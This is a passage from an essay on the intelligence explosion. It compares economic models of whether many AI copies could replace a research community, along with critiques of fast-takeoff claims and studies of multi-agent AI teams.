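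Chalmers had tried to avoid the problem by replacing intelligence with a "self-amplifying" capacity he called *G*. After hearing him speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that Chalmers had not specified what *G* was or how it related to other abilities. Chalmers's published paper gives programming ability as an example. That is more definite, but programming is only one of the skills in AI research, and a machine could become superb at it while people still had to choose the experiments.

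If *G* is skill at AI research as a whole, it has many dimensions again. But the research determines how much each skill is worth, so the weights are no longer a matter of taste. In the example, the figure of 226 days depends on the machine and the project. Kelly's objection therefore works well against a general ranking of minds but less well against a comparison on a particular job.

### A person and her tools

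An individual human is also hard to define. A researcher couldn't do research without her language, schooling, computer and library. Vinding counted all such things as tools, and Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas claim that human intelligence is already collective.

In the 2019 debate, Chalmers said half of his memories were on his phone or in the cloud, and wondered whether Google, Apple or Facebook had the largest part of his brain. In 2010 he had used current human standards as his baseline and counted technologically extended minds as artificial. Under those definitions, a person with good enough technology would be a greater-than-human AI.

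The human baseline has to be fixed at a particular date, because people's abilities change. Chalmers cites the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade, or 30 points over a century. That is enough to put today's average person in the top few per cent by the old standard. People can also lose skills. Dennett worried that they were forgetting how to read maps because they relied on satellite navigation. If researchers stopped writing code because AI did it for them, they could get worse at it, and a machine could overtake them without improving.

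If people may use the latest AI, the machine cannot win the comparison. A researcher who has the machine can do anything it can do by asking it, so the two together will do at least as well as the machine alone, as long as she knows when not to interfere. The machine could at most tie, once she no longer contributes anything. A comparison therefore has to specify what technology the people may use. One later definition limits them to 2010 technology.

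This doesn't by itself support a group threshold. Books, software and recorded experiments came from a community, but a machine can have them too. If both sides have the same library and computer, comparing one machine with one researcher is fair. The case for a group is stronger when a researcher depends on living colleagues who know things nobody has written down. Ted Hoff, for example, could have read everything published about chips and still needed Federico Faggin to make one.

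Other commentators on Chalmers's paper argued that human intelligence depends on a body and a culture. He replied that a developer could put the machine in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate a physical and cultural environment for it, though this might take more computing power. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines can never have these things. But if the machine needs other intelligent systems around it to work well, then matching even one person takes a group of systems.

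The objection also applies to groups, since a laboratory depends on the rest of society. If a machine can only be compared with a self-contained unit, that unit has to be something like the whole of society, and even society inherited its knowledge. It seems more sensible to accept that every human standard has an arbitrary boundary and to state where it is. For example, "as good as a researcher with 2020 software, the published literature and no colleagues" is a clumsy standard, but someone could test it.

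### Timing the research

Another option is to measure how much faster research goes, without comparing machines with people. If a laboratory used to need twelve months for a given improvement and now needs six, its research is twice as fast, whether its AI resembles an expert or a novice.

Everitt and colleagues report researcher Eric Drexler's view that AI development could become superhumanly intelligent through the gradual automation of its parts. Each tool might do a narrow job, and none would need to be an agent with its own goals. Comparisons with individuals could miss this change because nobody could point to the machine that passed the human level, but measuring development times would reveal it.

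People are still part of the measurement, however, because a speed-up needs a baseline, which is usually the pace that human researchers managed before AI helped much. Anthropic's policy uses such a baseline. In effect, it compares AI-assisted research with a past community, including the tools and computing power that community had.

The measured pace of research also depends on the scale used for progress. As the chess ratings suggest, research can go twice as fast by one measure and seven times as fast by another. Measuring a speedup doesn't identify its cause, either.

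Giving up comparisons between AI and people does the most harm to prediction. Suppose two laboratories both work 1.6 times as fast as they did without AI. In the first, AI has cut coding, which used to be 40 per cent of the work, to almost nothing but has not sped up any other task. In the second, AI makes every task 1.6 times as fast. If AI then doubles the speed of everything it helps with, the first laboratory reaches only about 1.63 times its original pace, while the second reaches 3.2 times. Their development times were identical before this improvement, so predicting the difference would have required comparing AI with the staff, task by task.

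Measuring the pace of research also reveals little about what the machines could do outside the laboratory. Chalmers used the term "correlation obstacle" for the possibility that the capacity that explodes may not bring the capacities people care about, such as curing diseases, waging war or making peace. He suspected that enough of them would follow, partly because a very good designer of AI could build other systems that had them. But a laboratory that measured only the pace of its own research would not find out which of these capacities its machines had gained.

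## 2017 to 2026: models of whether many copies can replace a research community

Whether copies of an AI can replace a community depends partly on quantities such as how much the thousandth researcher adds, or how much faster a laboratory runs once AI can do half its work. Economists combine such quantities in a research output function, a formula that gives the pace of progress from the amount and kind of research work done. Under the most widely used formula, enough copies of a mediocre AI can replace any researcher, but under a newer one, the pace of progress can soon reach a limit however many copies are added.

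### Researchers as interchangeable units

The standard function comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones (a different person from the Jones who studied inventors and the burden of knowledge). In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it improves. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. λ, which is at most 1, sets how much researchers lose by duplicating each other's work or having to coordinate, which economists call "stepping on toes". β, which is above 0, sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. (This λ and β are unrelated to the ones in Becker and Murphy's formula.)

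If λ is 0.5, the speed of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so twice as many make progress only 41 per cent faster, and 10,000 times as many make it 100 times as fast. If λ is 0.8, 10,000 times as many make it about 1,600 times as fast. Solomonoff's equations did not include these diminishing returns. With λ at 0.5, the hundredfold larger community he hoped for would speed up progress only tenfold.

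A single λ covers both the gains and the losses from working together. In the earlier example of Becker and Murphy's model, 25 specialists produced as much as 69 people working alone, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.3. Growth economists usually assume that the losses from duplicated work outweigh the gains, so they keep λ at 1 or below.

The more questionable assumption is that *L* is one total, to which every researcher adds some number of identical units. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If Radford does as much as 1,000 first-year computer science students, the function implies that 1,001 students do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and changing the number doesn't help, because for any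 finite number, a large enough group of students would still outperform Radford.

The standard function therefore has no threshold at the point where one copy matches one person, or where all the copies together match a laboratory. If each copy of an AI does a hundredth of a researcher's work, 100 copies replace one researcher and 100,000 copies replace a laboratory of 1,000.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used this approach to ask whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips. They estimated that the computing power needed to train a frontier model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems to match experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one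 second. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

They expect copies to get in each other's way less than people do. For instance, one copy could write a research plan and then duplicate itself to carry it out, so every worker would already understand the plan.

Treating researchers as interchangeable does less harm in their argument than in the Radford example, because they assume AI systems that can do every task of any remote worker in AI research. The copies already have all the community's skills, so only their number matters. Interchangeability is a much riskier assumption for systems that can do only part of the work.

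### When research produces more researchers

The feedback comes from the fact that better AI software lets the same chips do more research. If AI does all the work, labour is the computing power *C* that the laboratory devotes to research, multiplied by the efficiency of its AI, so L = C·A. Ord puts this into Jones's function and gets

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With *C* fixed, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many copies, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.41, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 1.32. The growth rate rises by 7 per cent. If β is 0.6 instead, it falls by 7 per cent. So a heavy duplication penalty doesn't rule out an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises slowly enough.

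Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI systems that write papers. At first, one system writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

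They sum up the process in one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. (In Jones's function, *r* is λ divided by β.) Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, but software can still improve a lot while progress is slowing. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still gets about 30 times better in under a year.

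Epoch AI estimated *r* by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

All these figures come from human communities. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers, and they had different teachers, training and ideas. Using the result to predict what AI copies will do requires assuming that a new copy adds as much as a new author did. It might add more, since every copy could be as good as the best author, or less, if it has the same ideas as the copies already running.

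Ord also notes that, because *A* stands for efficiency, this model describes a growing number of workers whose ability stays the same. He calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower limit on what might happen, because a laboratory could also use its AI to make more intelligent systems.

### Work that copies cannot do

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones proposed a different kind of model, in which production across the whole economy consists of many tasks and machines can do only some of them. Tadepalli applies this model to AI research, treating AI and human labour as interchangeable on the tasks that AI can do. Only people can do the remaining tasks, however many copies of the AI a laboratory runs.

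The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a number for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Tadepalli keeps it between 0 and 1, where a scarce task holds back the whole. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, *L* the human staff, and *X* the AI labour, measured in the number of researchers it is worth. If the laboratory divides the work as well as it can, its research capacity is

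R = [α^(1/σ)·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds as long as each automated task gets more labour than each task left to people. If AI can do so many tasks that its labour per task would fall below people's, they go back to working on some automated tasks, and capacity is L + X.

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. The table shows research capacity under his formula as a multiple of the human staff's capacity alone.

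| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10 times the staff | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 315 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | about 7,800 | about 134,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, AI labour worth 100 times the staff raises capacity about 5.5-fold. Running 100 times as many copies again adds less than a tenth, and no number of copies can raise capacity more than about 5.9-fold. At 90 per cent, the same 100-fold AI labour raises capacity about 68-fold. (Progress would speed up by less than this if the researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5, it would be about eight times as fast.)

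These ceilings depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0, meaning tasks can't substitute for each other at all, the ceiling is 2 when AI can do half the tasks and 10 when it can do 90 per cent. If σ is 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, the ceiling for half the tasks is 59. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research, so the table illustrates the model but doesn't predict a real laboratory's gains.

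In this model, matching one specialist is not enough. Suppose a laboratory's work consists of 20 equally large specialities, and an AI masters one of them completely. If σ is 0.61, even unlimited copies would raise the laboratory's capacity by only 14 per cent. If the AI masters 10 specialities, capacity can rise to at most 5.9 times its original level. The limit is 367 times for 18 specialities and about 2,170 times for 19. Most of the gain comes from the last few specialities, which fits much better with the view that an intelligence explosion needs AI that outperforms a community.

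If anything, the formula sets the laboratory's ceiling too high, because it assumes that people can move to whatever work is left. Eth and Davidson also expect people to move, writing that once AI can do 95 per cent of the tasks, people will concentrate on the last 5 per cent and give it 20 times as much effort. But a chip designer can't become an expert in training algorithms overnight. If nobody could change speciality, the ceiling would fall from 5.9 to about 3 with half the tasks automated, and from 367 to about 37 with 90 per cent automated.

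### Whether skills or copies run short

For an explosion in Tadepalli's model, AI has to keep learning new tasks and also keep getting cheaper to run. He calls the share of tasks it can do "capability", and the amount of work it does per unit of computing power "efficiency". When technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

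λη > β

λμ > (1−σ)β

Progress on one condition can't make up for failure of the other. If the efficiency condition fails, AI may learn more and more tasks, but a limited supply of AI labour has to cover them all, so total capacity can never exceed the staff plus that labour. If the capability condition fails, the laboratory has more and more copies, but they are held up by work that only people can do.

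Tadepalli expresses each condition as a measure of returns that must exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the same measure for the ceiling in the last column of the table.

He estimates that each year, AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Efficiency returns are therefore just above 1, at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. His sources on efficiency vary widely, with one implying more than a threefold gain each year and another only about 9 per cent.

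Nobody has published a full list of which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software. He uses the time that people took on 96 test tasks to estimate how much research consists of long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He estimates capability returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

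Tadepalli combined these uncertainties in a simulation with 200,000 random draws of the inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, producing an explosion. Only the capability condition held in 37 per cent, and only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. At his central estimates, a fall of about 6 per cent in efficiency returns would be enough to prevent an explosion.

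Tadepalli is more confident about which condition is harder to meet, because efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of the draws. A laboratory therefore seems more likely to run short of AI labour than to find that its AI can't learn the remaining tasks. This is surprising because the model is based on the idea that numbers can't replace skill.

The evidence on capability is weaker than the high figure makes it seem. The crucial estimate of how much work lies in long tasks depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. An AI could complete increasingly long tasks of this kind without getting much better at choosing research directions. If those choices are the last thing AI learns to do well, capability could still be what limits progress. Most of Tadepalli's data predate the speed-up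 that METR and others reported in 2026.

### An explosion in which people still have work

In the model, some tasks always require people, but progress can still accelerate if the share of those tasks shrinks fast enough. Suppose the share starts at 50 per cent and falls to about 20, then 8, then 3 per cent as the length of task that AI can complete doubles three times. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling that these tasks place on capacity rises about tenfold with each doubling, from 5.9 to about 60, then about 620, then more than 6,000.

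On this account, an explosion can begin before AI matches the community. AI could still be unable to do 3 per cent of the work, as long as that share keeps falling quickly. Matching the community wouldn't guarantee an explosion, since the efficiency condition has to hold however much of the work AI can do. The threshold is a rate of improvement, so a laboratory could cross it while its AI was still worse than some of its specialists at their own jobs.

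The group threshold still matters, however, because copies of an AI that lacks some of the community's skills can't make up for the gap by working harder, and the value of each new skill depends on how many others the AI already has. Judging how close a laboratory is to an intelligence explosion would still require comparing AI with all of the laboratory's specialists, as well as tracking how fast the number of tasks that only people can do is falling.

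Tadepalli assumes that this list shrinks at a steady rate relative to technology. That is a strong assumption, because the last few per cent might be much harder to automate than the rest. If automation stalled at 90 per cent, for example, the laboratory would still speed up enormously, but capacity could never exceed 367 times its original level.

Tadepalli also keeps part of the assumption he criticises. His model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task, so doing a task brilliantly counts the same as doing it adequately at low cost. If choosing research directions is one task, enough first-year students can still replace Radford at it. Tadepalli accepts this but finds it more plausible for one task than for research as a whole. Because of this assumption, his model leaves out an explosion driven by AI with far better research taste than any person.

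The model also does not cover what happens after AI can do everything. Some forecasters expect AI research to be close to fully automated within a few years, and Tadepalli thinks that scenario would require a different model.

### More researchers on the same computers

In these models, computing power runs the AI researchers. Real AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and adding a million researchers doesn't add any. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

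Whitfill and Wu also use an elasticity, but theirs relates research labour to computing power for experiments, rather than research tasks to each other as Tadepalli's does. If the elasticity is above 1, clever researchers can make up for having few experiments by choosing and designing them better. An explosion is then possible whenever λ is greater than β, as in the simple model. If the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers eventually achieves almost nothing, and progress could explode only if new ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

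To estimate the elasticity, they collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If a company responds by buying far more computing power per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing power would not prevent an explosion.

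They then repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments close to the size of the best current model each company could afford. Models had grown so much that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing got cheaper. This time, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

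The two versions make different assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, the higher estimate is more relevant. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 30 full-sized experiments a year. If its researchers can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run 30,000 a year instead. But if some ideas work only at full size, even a million copies would have to share 30 full-sized experiments a year to test them.

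The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how a company divided its computing power, from OpenAI in 2024, when it used a third as much for research as for training. They assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This in effect holds the number of full-sized experiments constant, although they wanted to measure its influence. They acknowledge that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. They also had to guess many of the wages and couldn't separate researchers from other staff.

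Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs, which could ease this bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, this gain cancels out because the same algorithms also make the best model more powerful, and experiments must then use more powerful models to stay close to the frontier. AI researchers could avoid this only by getting steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

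This matters for the comparison with a community because a laboratory's specialists have experience deciding which experiments should use scarce chips. Good research taste might let an AI population get by with few experiments, but adding copies wouldn't stop a population with poor taste from wasting them. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

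### How long each round takes

A laboratory has to finish building an AI before that AI can do any research. Ord argues that most models neglect this delay, the generation time. A differential equation leaves it out by treating progress as continuous, so that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next one.

Suppose a system's ability starts at 1, and each generation adds the square of the current ability. In a continuous model, ability would become infinite after a finite time. If each generation takes a year, ability instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million after five years. It never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date.

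Ord proves that when progress comes in steps, infinite growth in finite time requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. It also requires the gains to add up without limit. If the first generation takes six months and each one after that takes half as long as the last, they all fit into a year, and gains of the same size each time are enough. If generation times never fall below some minimum, growth can't become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each generation.

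Adding copies increases the improvement between generations of AI much more than it shortens the time between them. Suppose a generation takes six months of research and six months of training. If a million copies could do all of the research instantly, the next generation would still take six months, so the laboratory would produce two generations a year instead of one. The copies could make each generation much better than the last, but to produce more than two a year they would have to find ways to train models faster. Eth and Davidson think AI could keep shortening its own training runs, though not forever. Ord expects training time to reach some minimum.

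Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. As AI took over more of the research, the time needed to develop each generation of AI would shrink and growth would accelerate. Once that time could shrink no further, progress would continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate, then level off as AI approached some limit. Ord thinks even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration could be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

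Ord also describes a model in which researchers contribute more when they belong to a larger community, because they learn from each other. Each researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, so growing from 1,000 researchers to a million doubles what each one contributes. If this effect is strong enough, growth becomes faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Ord thinks that even mild duplication, or ideas that get slightly harder to find, could easily cancel out the effect.

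Ord shows that whether growth eventually becomes infinite depends on returns over the whole future course of the technology, so estimates of returns based on a few years of data can't settle it. Returns above 1 today are some evidence for an explosion, but they could fall later. Tadepalli gets a definite answer from historical data only because he assumes the relationships in his model stay constant.

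### Doubts about fast growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a broader case against expecting growth to keep accelerating. He is willing to suppose that machines may approach human intelligence, but not that they would become many times more intelligent soon afterwards. He thinks a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and gives examples of fast growth that stopped. For example, a 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

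Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, so later discoveries take more work. Pharmaceutical companies got more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive. He accepts that AI could avoid one cause of this decline, which is that people struggle to master a growing body of knowledge. But AI researchers would still be left with the discoveries that are harder to make.

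The models already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as β. This difficulty doesn't necessarily slow progress. Chips kept improving exponentially for decades while research productivity fell, because companies spent far more on research. Human societies can't increase research effort indefinitely, but AI might, if every improvement lets the same chips do more research. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad's examples show only that ideas get harder to find.

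His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Following Aghion and the two Joneses, he cites Amdahl's law, which caps the speedup of a process at tenfold if a tenth of it can't get faster. Tadepalli's model has the same cap when AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0. The cap is much higher when σ is 0.61, and it rises whenever AI learns another task, so a bottleneck stops an explosion only if AI can't keep reducing it. The best candidate for such a bottleneck is physical work, such as building factories and power plants.

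Thorstad also criticises Chalmers for supporting the proportionality thesis with a single example, the gap between Turing and an average person. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made, so it is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Ord later reached a similar conclusion mathematically. The same objection applies to today's estimates of returns, though they at least use many years of data.

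The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answered critics such as Thorstad by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and would be nearly as worrying for safety. This is a good reply to the demand for extraordinary evidence, because a 30-fold improvement in a year could be dangerous even if progress then slowed. They also defend the strong version, using their own mathematical model and evidence of fast progress in machine learning.

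In that model, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to computing power and efficiency, and each counts as much as a human researcher. One critic objected that two copies of an AI lack the different ideas and training that two people bring. He added that giving a chatbot more time to think improves its answers much less than proportionally. Kirk-Giannini replied that extra copies would work on different problems, so they shouldn't face the same diminishing returns as one system thinking longer about one question.

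Kirk-Giannini then imagined a talented researcher called Ava and a machine that could duplicate her. If a laboratory hires more and more engineers, it eventually has to take less able ones, but every copy of Ava is as good as the original. The copies start with the same knowledge and ideas, but they can retrain and develop new ideas, as human engineers do. He therefore expected research effort to rise almost in proportion to the number of copies. The critic agreed about the first few copies, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her biases and blind spots.

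Both could be right about different kinds of work. If the laboratory has 1,000 separate pieces of code to write, 1,000 Avas can write one each. But it might instead need one unusual idea that any given researcher has a 1 per cent chance of thinking of. Among 1,000 people who think independently, at least one will almost certainly think of it. If all 1,000 copies think exactly alike, the chance is still 1 per cent. Real copies fall in between, because they start from the same weights but can read different papers, run different experiments and make different random choices.

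## 2019 to 2026: whether a group of AI systems could cross the threshold together

An AI community could be a company staffed entirely by Avas, or it could combine different systems, each good at some parts of the work and bad at others. Bostrom's collective superintelligence and Hall's community of artificial scientists were early versions of the idea that many limited minds could together do what none could do alone. If this idea is right, AI could reach the group threshold without any single system that outperforms human experts at every part of the work.

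### AI development as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion is to automate the jobs in AI research one by one, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These jobs are loosely connected and none requires competence at everything, so a separate AI system, which he called a service, could do each one. As services take over more of the work, people move from technical jobs to describing what they want and judging the results. Better services speed up the development of the next ones, and this feedback loop can run without any system rewriting itself.

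Drexler thought this process could produce a general agent that improves itself, but did not require one. Such an agent would also be harder to build, because it would need all the development skills in one tightly integrated system. He complained that people who expected no explosion until such an agent existed had become complacent, and cited Chollet's and Kelly's essays as examples.

If Drexler is right, no single AI service has to match a whole person, so the single-person threshold no longer applies. The group threshold still does, because the services together have to do everything the laboratory's specialists do, or leave the rest to people. Drexler argued that if AI can automate any given set of human tasks, it can eventually automate all the tasks in AI research. But that could take a long time, and in Tadepalli's model most of the speed-up comes from the last few tasks.

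Automation has been gradual so far, as Drexler expected. But laboratories have mostly used one general model for many jobs, rather than the many distinct systems he expected.

### Patchwork AGI

Drexler's services are things that developers build on purpose. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider a group that might form without anyone planning it. They call it "patchwork AGI", a network of AI agents that can together do any task people routinely do, although no agent in it can. It could come about like this:

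1. Each agent is good at some tasks and bad at others.
2. Developers give agents different tools and instructions, which makes them more specialised. Customers encourage this by choosing a cheap specialist when it is good enough.
3. Shared communication standards let agents find each other and exchange work.
4. An agent that can't do a task passes it to one that can, or splits it into parts for several others.
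5. The network eventually covers so many kinds of task that it has general intelligence as a group.

Their example is a group of agents producing a financial report. One coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. None of them could produce the report alone. But these agents differ mainly in their tools, so giving all the tools to one capable agent might work just as well. A patchwork of agents that know different things would be more interesting.

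Tomašev and colleagues think the last step could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a much better way of assigning tasks. Tests of individual systems would miss it. They suggest looking for tasks that groups of agents routinely solve and no single member can, and for clusters of agents that keep working together. They would still count a network that hired people for narrow or physical jobs as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

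This definition is close to the typical-person benchmark, so a patchwork AGI might be unable to start an intelligence explosion. To start one, the network would have to do the sixty or so tasks on Epoch AI's list of frontier research work, though it could be useless at almost everything else.

### Whether past leaps in intelligence were explosions

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new kind of social group, while individual brains stayed much the same. Primates became more intelligent as their groups got larger. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions make plans that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, so in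 their view the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, and think it has already begun.

These cases are good evidence that groups can do things none of their members can, but much weaker evidence of acceleration. Evans and colleagues give no growth rates for any of them. The Sumerian accounting system, for example, could have stayed the same for centuries and still outperformed every scribe.

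Growth has sped up over human history. Robin Hanson has estimated that the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years among hunter-gatherers, about every 900 years after farming began, and about every 15 years after the industrial revolution. But by these figures growth was roughly steady within each era and jumped with farming and industry, which aren't among the cases that Evans and colleagues describe. Writing, which is one of their cases, appeared thousands of years after farming began. The gaps between their cases do get shorter, since language is at least tens of thousands of years older than writing, and writing is about 5,000 years older than language models. However, different milestones could give a different pattern.

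For a group's progress to accelerate, its gains have to lead to further gains. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, distinguish this from adding more agents. Suppose specialisation lets 90 agents in a group of 100 do the work that all 100 did before. The other ten can take on something new, so the group gets about 11 per cent more done. If the group can then specialise further, the gains compound. Human societies have done this. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to spend his days farming or hunting. They call the equivalent process in AI "cooperative" recursive self-improvement, but they don't know whether it will matter much. They write that specialisation among today's agents is "often superficial" and that most of the gains come from working in parallel.

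### A community inside one model

Evans and colleagues also claim that a single AI model can contain a community. They base this on a study that two of them worked on, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same foundations, then had another AI model label the reasoning. When the chains of thought were equally long, R1 was about 34 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to switch perspective.

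To find out whether this helped, the researchers tested a smaller model trained to imitate R1. They found an internal feature that was active on conversational expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. (A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4.) Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while suppressing the feature lowered it to 23.8 per cent.

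In another experiment, small models learned to imitate either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems, and were then rewarded for correct answers. After 40 steps of reward training, one model was right about 38 per cent of the time if it had learned from dialogues and 28 per cent if from monologues. For a different model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent.

Simulating a debate therefore seems to help a model reason, at least when the model is small and the task is simple. But strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its work more often, and that alone might explain the improvement. A model with no dialogue training also caught up eventually. The voices in the debate all come from the same weights, so one can correct another's mistake, but unlike the specialists a laboratory hires, none has knowledge that the others lack.

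### When teams of agents help

Separate agents can at least use different tools, read different documents and work at the same time. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, team design and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every set-up got the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

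Teams did best when they could divide the work. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent, in relative terms. On web research, agents that talked directly to each other scored 9.2 per cent higher. But on a planning task in which each step depended on the ones before it, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Because the budget was fixed, each team member had a smaller share for reasoning and used some of it to send messages.

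Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The 45 per cent figure is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained less than half of the variation in the results. Teams whose members worked separately multiplied errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator that checked the work.

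*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses a simple model to show how discussion can make a good team worse. Suppose that in each round, 20 per cent of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10 per cent of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. A team that starts with half its agents right improves to 55 per cent after one round. A team that starts at 80 per cent falls to 76 per cent, because it has many more right answers to lose. With enough rounds, both teams approach 67 per cent.

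Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also examined results from nine earlier studies to see whether teams still did better when a single model got more attempts. Five agents that debate for two rounds produce ten answers, so beating a model that answers once proves little. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared once the single model could also answer several times and take a vote. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines that used this kind of voting or had a matched budget.

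Longer tasks give agents more to tell each other. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 12 tasks that each lasted 12 hours and that a program could score, including machine learning, writing fast code for AI chips and formal mathematics. The agents were all copies of one fairly small model, and teammates could post their findings on a shared forum. The best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one task, writing a computer-checkable proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

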